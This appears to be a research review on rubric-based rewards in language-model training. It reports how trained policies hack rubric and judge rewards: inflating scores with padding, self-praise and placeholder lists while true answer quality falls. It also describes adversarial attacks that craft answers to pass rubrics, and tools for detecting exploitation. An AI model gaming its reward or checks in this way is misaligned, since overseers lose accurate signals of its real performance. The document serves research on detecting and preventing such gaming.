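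Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included criteria for typical faults in answers. Removing these criteria left the trained policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that useful fault criteria are hard to generate because the writer has to anticipate the model's most common or serious failures. This presumably gets harder during training, as the policy's answers change while the rubric stays fixed. *RubricArmor* (2026) is one of several attempts to repair rubrics.

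The explanation fits the data, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by training another policy on a rubric that gives faults more weight. They ran each training configuration only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance. The comparison with and without the rubric used only the 7-billion-parameter policy, which is small by current standards. The panel's verdicts on single criteria matched experts' about as well as experts typically match one another, but no people compared the trained model's answers with the untrained model's.

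### Replications and a rival explanation

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), a team also partly from Scale AI, found the same pattern of verifier error in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained newer models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had both the training judge and a stronger judge score the models' answers to questions from other sources. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Almost all of the training judge's errors were in the trained model's favour. Late in training, answers consisted largely of repeated headings and lists of placeholders. Because both judges used rubrics, the study provides little evidence about what rubrics omit.

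Judges can also have biases that no rubric mentions. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias, such as favouring self-praise, to a judge's score. The policy learned to exploit it in six of eight settings. In the other two, it apparently encountered the rewarded behaviour too rarely to learn it.

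The closest replication of the reversal is *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which repeated each main training run three times. It measured a medical policy on two sets of HealthBench criteria. The first set was specific to each question and resembled the training rubrics. The second contained criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. For a 4-billion-parameter model, training raised the score on the question-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered the score on the doctors' criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

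The researchers attribute much of the damage to how the reward adds up the criteria rather than to what the criteria leave out. In a sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing a vital one. They edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a smaller change than a harmless paraphrase produced.

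They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the criteria were combined. When answers earned credit for a group of criteria only by meeting all of them, the score on the doctors' criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the judge read the full list and gave a single mark, the score was 36.7. Cutting the length of the answers by 42% raised the score only to 27.1. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that the scoring rule affects behaviour. Its alternative to the usual weighted reward made typical answers 11% to 48% shorter.

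Changing how the criteria combined thus recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss. That is strong evidence that a complete list could still make a bad reward, but it leaves most of the loss unexplained. Omissions probably account for some of the rest. In the same editing test, an answer that recommended a needless and risky medical test lost no points for it, because no criterion forbade it.

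The harm also depended on the task. Two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. They almost always preferred the trained model for writing tasks, and preferred it in most comparisons for general dialogue. In science, one judge chose the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Such a large disagreement is a reason for caution about all results based on model judges' preferences, including those in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

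### More criteria

Longer rubrics seem to help a judge compare finished work. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested judges that chose the better of two outputs from generative models. Going from one criterion to five improved their accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but going from five to ten added 1.9 points, and going from ten to twenty added another 2.3. The extra criteria helped most when the two outputs were close in quality.

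The evidence from training is mixed. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench after training with full rubrics and 34.9% with only the criteria marked essential. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length much more widely, from 5–8 criteria to 40–50. The longest rubrics gave a higher average score than the shortest on tests that required searching for information (50.6 versus 48.7), but a lower one on tests of expert knowledge and reasoning (69.0 versus 72.8). Mei and colleagues conclude that search tasks benefit from broad coverage, while reasoning tasks need a reward focused on a few logical requirements. Their results only partly fit this conclusion, because rubrics with 15–25 criteria did worst on both kinds of test.

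A longer rubric also repeats any misunderstanding of the request across more criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to "improve my Spanish". A rubric writer who takes this literally may reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and could write dozens of precise criteria for such lists even though they are no use to someone who already speaks the language. The experts whose method the paper describes therefore read several model answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria.

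## Can missing criteria be found and repaired?

Reading a few answers before writing a rubric reveals only the omissions that those answers happen to expose. Researchers have tried several ways of finding more:

| Way of finding an omission | What it needs | What it can catch | What it must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether any weights fit a person's choices | Choices between pairs of answers | Signs that something is wrong with the list | Which criterion is missing |
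| Attacking the rubric before training | A model that can write bad answers and a judge that recognises them | Faults that no policy has produced yet | Faults the attacker doesn't think of or the judge doesn't recognise |
| Comparing answers during training | Answers that differ from one another | Faults and merits as they appear | Anything that all the answers share |
| Treating the target as evidence | Knowledge of the cases its designer had in mind | Features that those cases never tested | Considerations the scorer has no way to represent |

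A few choices can be enough to show that no positive weighting of a rubric's criteria explains a marker's preferences. Suppose a rubric scores essays on grammar and structure, and a marker prefers an essay that is one point better on grammar and two points worse on structure than another. Grammar must then count more than twice as much as structure. In a second pair, she prefers the essay that is one point worse on grammar and one point better on structure, so structure must count more than grammar. No such weights fit both choices. She may be responding to a third quality, such as the argument, but she may also be inconsistent or combining the two criteria in some way other than a weighted sum. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applies this kind of test to the choices of 80 people. It cautions that weights that fit a few choices still need a separate check.

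### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had a language model exploit each rubric before a policy got the chance. Their method, RubricArmor, works like this:

1. A language model writes a rubric from the question alone.
2. An attacker, also a language model, writes a complete answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but fail the task. It also states what is wrong with the answer.
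3. A verifier marks the answer criterion by criterion. The attack goes ahead only if the answer gets full marks.
4. A quality judge reads the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the marks. It decides whether the defect is really there and whether it does serious harm.
5. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect. The verifier then marks the same answer again, and the answer must fail at least one criterion. A reviewer checks that it fails because of a justified change and that the new rubric still allows other correct answers.

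The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

In one example, the original rubric checked only the name of France's capital, so an answer that correctly named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric adds the missing factual check. In another example, the criterion was too loose. It asked for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains, and a wrong one passed.

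Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A rubric was right about a pair if it gave the better answer the higher score, and a tie counted as half right. On average, RubricArmor's rubrics were right 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the strongest earlier method, which refines criteria by comparing good answers.

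Both the bad answer and the intention to exploit the rubric mattered. When the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, accuracy was 71.7%. On one set of difficult chat questions, it was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for the unrepaired rubrics, possibly because repairs for imaginary defects penalised good answers. When the attacker wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric but had no deliberate fault, and no judge confirmed a defect, accuracy was 72.8%.

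On one group of tests, the average number of criteria per rubric rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so many of the repairs must have rewritten existing criteria. Because the rubrics have so few criteria, all weighted equally, two answers will often tie, and some of the gain may come from stricter wording that breaks those ties. The test pairs also contain ordinary answers, so the accuracy figures don't show how many successful attacks remain.

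Training results suggest that the repairs are useful anyway. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 real questions to chatbots, comparing RubricArmor with four other ways of generating the rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. The strongest earlier method was slightly ahead in the other two, which were win rates for one policy without adjustment for length or formatting. The policies trained with RubricArmor also had the highest average scores on difficult medical conversations, although their training questions were general. The benefit varied a lot. After adjusting for length, one policy's win rate on a general test rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, while another's rose only from 40.0% to 42.4%.

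### Revising the rubric during training

An attacker has to guess what a policy will do, but a developer can wait and revise the rubric as the policy's answers change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about updating a proxy assumes that people know which neglected attribute now matters most. With online revision, developers try to find this out from the answers.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, started with human-written rubrics. At each training step, they paired eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. A language model listed the differences in each pair that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into weighted criteria. Removing duplicates left about eight new criteria per question.

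Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this. One adds an irrelevant remark about the solubility of calcium carbonate, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. The rubric scores them equally, but comparing them suggests penalizing the first addition and rewarding the second. The second addition is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A language model that fails to detect this error could write a criterion that rewards it.

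Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. If the true reward is a weighted sum of written and unwritten criteria, then

error in the training update ≤ c × total weight of the unwritten criteria

where c depends on the policy. Each genuine criterion that someone adds with the right weight lowers this limit. The formula gives no such assurance about a mistaken criterion.

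They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. One of their measures was AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a judge without a rubric compares the model's answers with those of a reference model:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
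| The same, plus criteria drawn from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from longer answers. Once the benchmark adjusts for length, the human-written rubrics bring no gain, and the new criteria add 2.4 points. On held-out questions scored only with human-written rubrics, training with the new criteria raised the score from 61.0 to 63.2 for general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 for expert ones. These gains are small, but they can't have come from satisfying the added criteria alone, because the test rubrics didn't include those criteria.

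The instructions require the language model to draw every new criterion from something in one of the answers, not from its own knowledge. This prevents the model from inventing requirements, but if every answer leaves out the same warning, comparing them will not reveal that it is missing.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, partly avoided this problem by giving the rubric writer outside information. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long reports with citations. Before training, the rubric writer, a language model, searched for documents relevant to each question and then wrote criteria. During training, it read all the answers to a question from the model being trained, along with what that model had found, and added criteria for new merits and faults. For example, a new criterion can penalise copying sources word for word, which can make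 a model's citations look accurate.

To limit the number of added criteria, Shao and colleagues deleted those on which all answers scored the same and kept those that separated the answers most. If every answer copies its sources, all of them score the same on the criterion against copying, so it is deleted. The deletion does no harm at that step, because the model learns only from differences between answers to the same question. But a fault present in every answer then goes uncorrected, even after the rubric writer has noticed it.

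Training without the added criteria lowered average performance by up to two points, and the gap widened as training went on. The method also worked when a much weaker model, the same 8-billion-parameter model from which the policy started, served as both rubric writer and judge. After 1,000 steps, that version gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the version using OpenAI's models.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training the rubric writer alongside the policy. The writer earns a reward for rubrics that separate the policy's answers, cover different qualities and help the policy revise its work. To stop the writer from drifting towards arbitrary criteria, Ding and colleagues also reward rubrics that resemble one prepared in advance. This discourages the criteria that the prepared rubric left out. They also report gains from a version without a prepared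 rubric, but nothing in that version's reward connects the new criteria to what people wanted.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues at Scale AI tested in the experiments described earlier, makes a rubric harder to exploit without changing its criteria. Each training step leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward but always keeps at least three. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned to open every answer with a neat summary to look well organised, the summary now raises its reward only at steps where organisation is scored.

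The Scale AI team inferred reward hacking when the training judge's score rose while the stronger judge's score fell. The size of the gap between the two scores would be misleading on its own, since a judge that is always too generous creates a gap without any hacking. The team also counted the criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected.

For the largest model, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The share of criteria wrongly credited fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked even better, because a near-duplicate left in place can still reward the same trick. Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

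Most of these results come from single training runs, and they show that dropout slows the decline more than that it produces better policies. In medicine, the best score during training was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without, so a developer who stopped at the peak would have gained little from dropout. It is more useful to a developer who can't afford to find the peak with the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge. Even with half of the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak.

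Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. If each criterion stays in with probability 1 − f, then, before dividing by the total weight,

average score = (1 − f) × score on the full rubric

A criterion that was never written into the rubric cannot affect the score, whether the scorer uses the whole rubric or only part of it. The answer that places Paris in Asia met every criterion in the original rubric, so it would get full marks on any subset of those criteria.

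### Treating the stated target as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should treat its stated target as evidence of what the designer wanted. The machine should also take into account which situations the designer was thinking about. They assume that designers tend to choose targets that lead to good behaviour in those situations:

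chance of choosing a target ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there)

The constant β is larger for more careful designers. The machine can estimate what the designer truly values by using the rules of probability to work backwards from the chosen target.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to cross a park, and the only map she considers has grass and a dirt path. She can tell the robot to avoid grass, so that it takes the path, or to ignore grass, so that it takes a short cut. With invented values and β = 1, her choices would be:

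| What she truly wants | Value of the path | Value of the short cut | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect the grass | 3 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Speed alone | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

She writes "avoid grass". If both aims were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants to protect the grass is now 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77.

The robot then meets lava, which her instructions don't mention. The original map had no lava, so the value of each route on it was the same whether lava is deadly or harmless. She was equally likely to write those instructions in either case, so the robot can't learn anything about lava from them. Suppose crossing the lava is worth 5 if it is harmless and −95 if it is deadly, while a detour is worth 3. A robot that takes its target literally sees no penalty for lava and crosses it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the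 worst case it considers possible, so it takes the detour.

The same reasoning applies to essay scoring. If every essay the designers considered made sense, adding a criterion for making sense would have changed their ranking little. Its absence is therefore no evidence that sense doesn't matter, and the scorer should treat its own high mark for a BABEL essay as unreliable.

In small simulated worlds, the method avoided most of the lava that a robot following its stated reward literally drove into. It also helped when two sensors had always agreed on the original map but disagreed on the new one, because the robot went to targets that both sensors recognised. In a harder test, the designer provided only raw measurements of the terrain and no lava detector, and the robot still learned to be careful. The method did worse when software had first sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target,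 because the robot then had the harder task of finding a reward based on the raw measurements that would explain behaviour planned on the sorted terrain.

The robot's caution would make it avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A cautious essay scorer would likewise mark down a brilliant essay of an unfamiliar kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question. The method also considers only rewards that it can build from the features it has, so it could not identify argument as a missing criterion in a program like e-rater, which has no measure of argument.

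*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, states two other requirements: the machine must know which targets the designer could have chosen and how it would have behaved under each. That is feasible for a few numerical weights but much harder for a rubric in ordinary language. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as evidence of what they want. The paper reports less work for designers and better performance overall. This method could reveal how the designer views lava only if at least one environment contains lava.

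### Does repair converge?

RubricArmor's accuracy rises quickly over the first few rounds and then levels off, and repair stops early for more than half of the questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe this as convergence. It shows that new attacks no longer lead to accepted repairs, but not that the rubric is complete. The attacker, quality judge, repair model and reviewer all run on the same underlying language model. If that model doesn't detect a fault, no attack based on it will count as a success, and the rubric will stop changing while the criterion is still missing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can also end up in the repaired rubric.

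Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, measured how much depends on the judge. They had 11 language models write rubrics for questions that can't be answered from the supplied documents. One question asks for a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the documents contain no trials on preventing infection. A generated rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero. An attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no figure scored 36.

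Each question came with a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must do and must not claim. An attack succeeded if it scored at least as high as the honest answer and a checking model found that it violated the certificate. On the main set of 150 questions, attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. On 45 especially difficult questions, no attack succeeded against rubrics written to follow the certificates. A rubric can apparently enforce the limits of an honest answer once someone has stated them. General advice to reward faithful use of the evidence was less effective, and attacks still succeeded against 22% to 49% of the rubrics that three models wrote with it.

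Qin and colleagues then kept 45 rubrics, the attacks on them and all the scores the same, and changed only the checking model. The first checker found 15 successful attacks, the second 34 and the third 30. All three had the same certificates, so their results differed only on whether an answer violated a stated rule. Someone using the first checker would have left 19 rubrics unrepaired that the second would have flagged. It isn't clear which checker was right, and the stricter one isn't necessarily better, since repairing imaginary defects can make a rubric worse.

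A certificate can itself have gaps. Qin and colleagues corrected an early certificate, for a question about vitamin D and mortality, that accepted a confident "no" although the evidence was too weak for either answer. A later audit also found that some of the supposedly honest answers used for comparison omitted things their certificates required.

Repair is still easier than writing a complete list, because the judge only has to recognise a defect when it sees one. Almost anyone can see that Paris isn't in Asia, and a doctor can spot a needless and risky test that no criterion forbids. Spotting the defect in the limewater example takes some chemistry. Defects are much harder to recognise in the scholarship fund's case. An attacker could invent an applicant with excellent grades and no promise, but the committee might not recognise what was wrong with the application, and would have to wait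 ten years for the student's career to show it.

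## Can a scorer that understands the purpose supply the missing criteria itself?

The quality judge in RubricArmor isn't given the rubric, but it can still detect that an answer placing Paris in Asia is wrong. If a language model can detect such faults without a rubric, it might seem simpler to let it do the scoring and not write one.

This possibility bears on the first step of the sceptical argument, that a machine scorer responds only to its target. Suppose the scholarship fund gives a language model two applications and asks only which applicant should get the award. One applicant mentions nursing a dying parent, and the model picks her partly for that reason. If the target is the question in the prompt, the model has responded to something the target leaves out, and the first step is false.

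The sceptic can reply that the target also includes whatever the model learned in training about who deserves a scholarship. This makes the first step true, but it removes most of the support for the second step, that no target contains everything a good scorer weighs. The evidence for the second step was that people fail to write complete targets. Nobody wrote this target, so someone has to examine the model's judgements to find out what the target leaves out.

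The strict argument therefore fails for language models, however one defines the target, but that doesn't make them good scorers. A model may correctly identify the fund's aims and still give scores that depend on something else, such as the length of the application. It may also score ordinary applications well but fail once applicants or AI systems search for whatever earns a high score.

### Implied terms

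Human contracts have gaps and usually work anyway. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why with the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. After training, a vase appears in its path. The reward takes no account of vases, so the robot ignores the vase and may knock it over. A person paid for each box will walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases.

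She does so because her contract has implied terms, which are obligations that courts and custom read into an agreement beyond its written words. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad name with other employers, and she may feel ashamed. Teachers who mark essays for grammar and structure also work under implied terms. They know that an essay has to make sense, even if the rubric doesn't mention it.

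A list of implied terms would be as hard to complete as the contract itself, because the terms depend on circumstances. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain equipment that badly injured patients urgently need. It may be unacceptable if the vase is also sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible gets some of these cases wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that a machine instead needs to be able to predict what a community would condemn in a given situation, and to weigh that condemnation against an action when it chooses what to do, roughly as guilt and shame lead people to do.

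They distinguish this from learning preferences, which belong to individuals, whereas norms emerge from the behaviour of a group. One committee member might prefer applicants who write with humour, but applicants and the public would not accept a lack of humour as a reason to refuse someone a scholarship. Developers who train a judge on individuals' choices between answers may therefore teach it preferences along with norms.

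When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote this in 2018, the ability to read norms was a research goal. Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of text in which people argue, apologise and complain about one another's conduct. They can usually explain why breaking the vase is wrong in one case and right in another, and model judges given no rubric have noticed faults in medical answers that the rubrics missed. So models now have access to much of what a human contractor knows.

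Accountability is harder to supply. A human marker who gives full marks to nonsense may have to answer for it. A language model faces no such consequence, so its knowledge of norms affects its scores only as far as its training has connected the two.

### A dispute about wishes

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about how much a machine's knowledge of human values is worth. Much of the argument goes back to a thought experiment in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It describes an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and asks for the greatest possible distance between her and the centre of the building.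 The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's judgements of outcomes depend on a great many values.
2. A wish mentions only a few of them.
3. A powerful enough search will find outcomes that fulfil the wish and violate the other values.
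4. So a wish is safe only if whatever grants it shares all of the wisher's criteria.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with further questions about the mother. The user would let the family dog die to save her, but would rather not. Trading a convicted murderer's life for hers is a harder case, and it is harder still if he dies trying to rescue her. The third premise resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's later theorem that a machine pushes omitted attributes to their lowest possible values. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

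Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accepts that human values are complex but denies that this is a serious obstacle to stating them. He argues that programmers can't write the values out by hand, but an AI can learn them from data. A short wish can then draw on nearly all of them by referring to the AI's judgement of what is good. His evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant.

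Barnett claimed that people could ask GPT-4 about an outcome and get a usable verdict, nearly as good as an average person's. This is a stronger claim than that GPT-4 understood human values, since a machine could understand them and still lie or stay silent. He considered an average person's standard high enough because Yudkowsky's story is about the judgements the user would make, not those of an ideal judge. But he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about acting on its verdicts.

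Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, complexity matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. They might be part of such a machine, but they are no reason to expect that anyone can build one. In 2024 he added a note to the original essay making the same distinction.

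Another participant defended Yudkowsky's position by arguing that reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs. A machine that reasons badly about economics will make wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a machine with bad values may predict just as well as one with good values, so getting better at prediction does not correct its values. A critic objected that developers decide what training penalises and can penalise bad values too. The defender replied that a machine with half of people's values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. The critic disagreed, arguing that a model that had learned never to lie would lose reward in cases where lying is right, and so would learn the exception.

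The critic's example works only if such a case comes up in training and the scorer grades it correctly. To do that, the scorer would already need the missing criterion, which is what developers were trying to supply.

Barnett has the stronger position when the task is to score a fixed set of cases. The fund needs only verdicts on applications, and a model that gives roughly human verdicts when asked can provide them even if it has no goals. Yudkowsky's reply matters more when the verdicts train another model. The judge's knowledge can then reach that second model only through scores, and the second model may learn something else that earns the same scores.

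One participant also doubted that short instructions to consult a model are worth much, since "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is just as short. Others replied that a stranger on the phone lacks the context and is too slow to consult about every decision. That is a good reply for scoring, because a language model can read every answer in a training run, but it doesn't show that the model's verdicts are good.

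Another contributor to the discussion accepted that current language models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether this would survive much stronger optimisation pressure. The contributor would have been more optimistic if models had resisted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) without separate filters. A scorer faces a similar test whenever an answer contains something put there to win marks.

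A year later, Barnett restated his main point that language models usually carry out instructions as users meant them, and do not pursue a literal reading to a harmful extreme. Models have become much more capable since then, so it is hard to maintain that they don't understand what people mean. But ordinary use reveals little about how a judge will perform when a policy sends it thousands of answers, with each batch adjusted to the judge's earlier scores.

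### What a judge adds of its own

Wang and colleagues, the team that trained policies against judges with known biases, treat a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many answers, but bias does not. A policy can therefore raise its score by producing more of whatever the judge is biased towards, while true quality stays the same or falls.

In ordinary training, nobody can observe the three parts separately, so Wang and colleagues built a judge in which they could. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter model scored each answer against a rubric. Another copy checked the answer for one feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. That bonus was large, since the researchers counted a task as completed when the first copy's score was above 0.5. They trained the policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the total. In separate runs, the rewarded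 feature was the use of certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

The researchers ran the experiment on general instructions and on medical conversations from HealthBench. In the six runs where the policy learned to exploit the bias, they determined when the exploitation began by looking for a growing gap between the total score and the rubric score, and for the feature becoming more common among high-scoring answers.

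| Training tasks | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio | Later test score (without the bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Medical | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| General | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| General | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 (47.4) |
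| General | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 (33.3) |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It compares the odds that a successful answer had the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one did, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Such features generally took longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself reinforces a feature that often appears in good answers, whereas the policy has to find an unhelpful feature through exploration.

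Self-praise took longest to appear and did the most damage. The medical policy that learned it ended with a score below the untrained model's 42.8. A developer who tested the judge in a 300-step run would probably have found nothing wrong.

The fixed format spread slowly after it first appeared, apparently because the policy had trouble producing it. When the researchers directly asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the other three in at least 95%. Limited ability can therefore delay a policy from exploiting a judge's flaws, but a more capable policy would exploit them sooner.

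The study covers six runs with one small policy, and the biases were artificial. The features took hold in a similar order with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, so the order doesn't depend on the exact size of the bias. The study measures how training amplifies a judge's existing bias, but it doesn't measure how strong such biases are in unaltered judges. A language model with a rubric also scored the "true quality", so the results miss any fault that this model overlooks.

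Wang and colleagues cite research showing that judges are biased towards long answers, flattery, answers that vouch for their own correctness, and certain surface forms. Checking with a second judge may not help if it shares these biases. On a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the policy that had learned self-praise from general instructions scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although it had become much worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model making the comparisons was biased towards some of the same features.

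A judge may also favour text like its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing.

This matters if the judge is to supply criteria that nobody wrote down, because along with the requirement that an essay make sense, it may supply a preference for essays that resemble its own. Developers sometimes use the same model as the judge and as the starting point for the policy, as Shao and colleagues did in one version of their system. The preference could then reward the policy for writing the way it already does. In the fund's case, applicants who got help from the scoring model could gain an advantage over those who wrote their own essays.

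A rubric doesn't remove such biases, and the judge that Wang and colleagues altered had a rubric. But it gives a reviewer something to compare the score with. If an answer meets few of the criteria and still gets a high score, the reviewer has a reason to look for the cause.

### Rules and standards

How much to leave to a judge is an old problem in law. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis of the problem, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. A rule's content is settled before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, while a court settles a standard's content afterwards, as with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. The distinction doesn't depend on length, so a rubric with forty criteria such as whether an answer is "clear" or "appropriate" is a list of forty standards.

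Kaplow compares their costs. A rule takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work to apply and makes it harder for people to predict how a court will treat them. Leaving prediction aside, a rule becomes the cheaper option above a certain number of cases:

break-even number of cases = extra cost of writing the rule / extra cost of applying the standard to one case

Suppose the fund's committee needs 60 hours to agree on a full scoring rule and 4 hours to agree on a short statement of purpose. A reader needs 5 minutes to score an application by the rule and 25 minutes to judge it by the statement. The rule takes 56 more hours to agree on but saves 20 minutes per application, so it saves time overall once there are more than 168 applications.

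A language model changes this calculation because it can apply the statement of purpose almost as easily as the rule. The break-even number becomes so large that the committee might never save time by writing the rule. But applicants still have the same extra work. If 500 of them each spend an extra hour working out what the fund wants, they lose 500 hours in total, while the committee saves 56.

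Vagueness can also protect a scorer from being gamed. An applicant who doesn't know that the fund's formula subtracts points for paid work has no reason to hide a job. This protection is weak when the scorer trains an AI system, because the system receives a score for every answer. Training will tend to adapt the system's answers to how the scorer applies the standard in practice, including its biases, even if nobody has stated them.

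OpenAI has moved some way towards standards in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The Spec is not a scoring rubric, but its drafters face the same choice. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retires much of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's reason is that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

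The new version still requires models to stay within firm boundaries and accept human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Treating instructions this way is similar to inverse reward design, in which a machine treats its stated target as evidence of what the designer wanted.

The practical change may be modest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious fault, because a standard gets most of its content from decisions in difficult cases. The update is evidence of what one leading developer believes its models can handle, but much weaker evidence that they handle it well.

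### Inspection, consistency and appeal

A scorer is harder to check when its criteria are implicit. Anyone who reads the fund's original formula can see the penalty for paid work. To find a similar penalty in a language model's judgements, someone would first have to suspect it, then submit pairs of applications that differ only in the hours worked and compare the scores. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that a core reason for having a Spec is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. Readers can learn less about what a model will do from a document that leaves more to the model's judgement.

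Outsiders can still recover some hidden criteria from behaviour. Wang and colleagues built a tool that looked for exploitation in training records without access to the separate parts of the score. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. The best version detected exploitation in all six runs and placed its start within 20 steps of the true start on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. The method depends on a change over time, so it has nothing to compare when a judge has had the same bias from the beginning and scores a single pile of applications.

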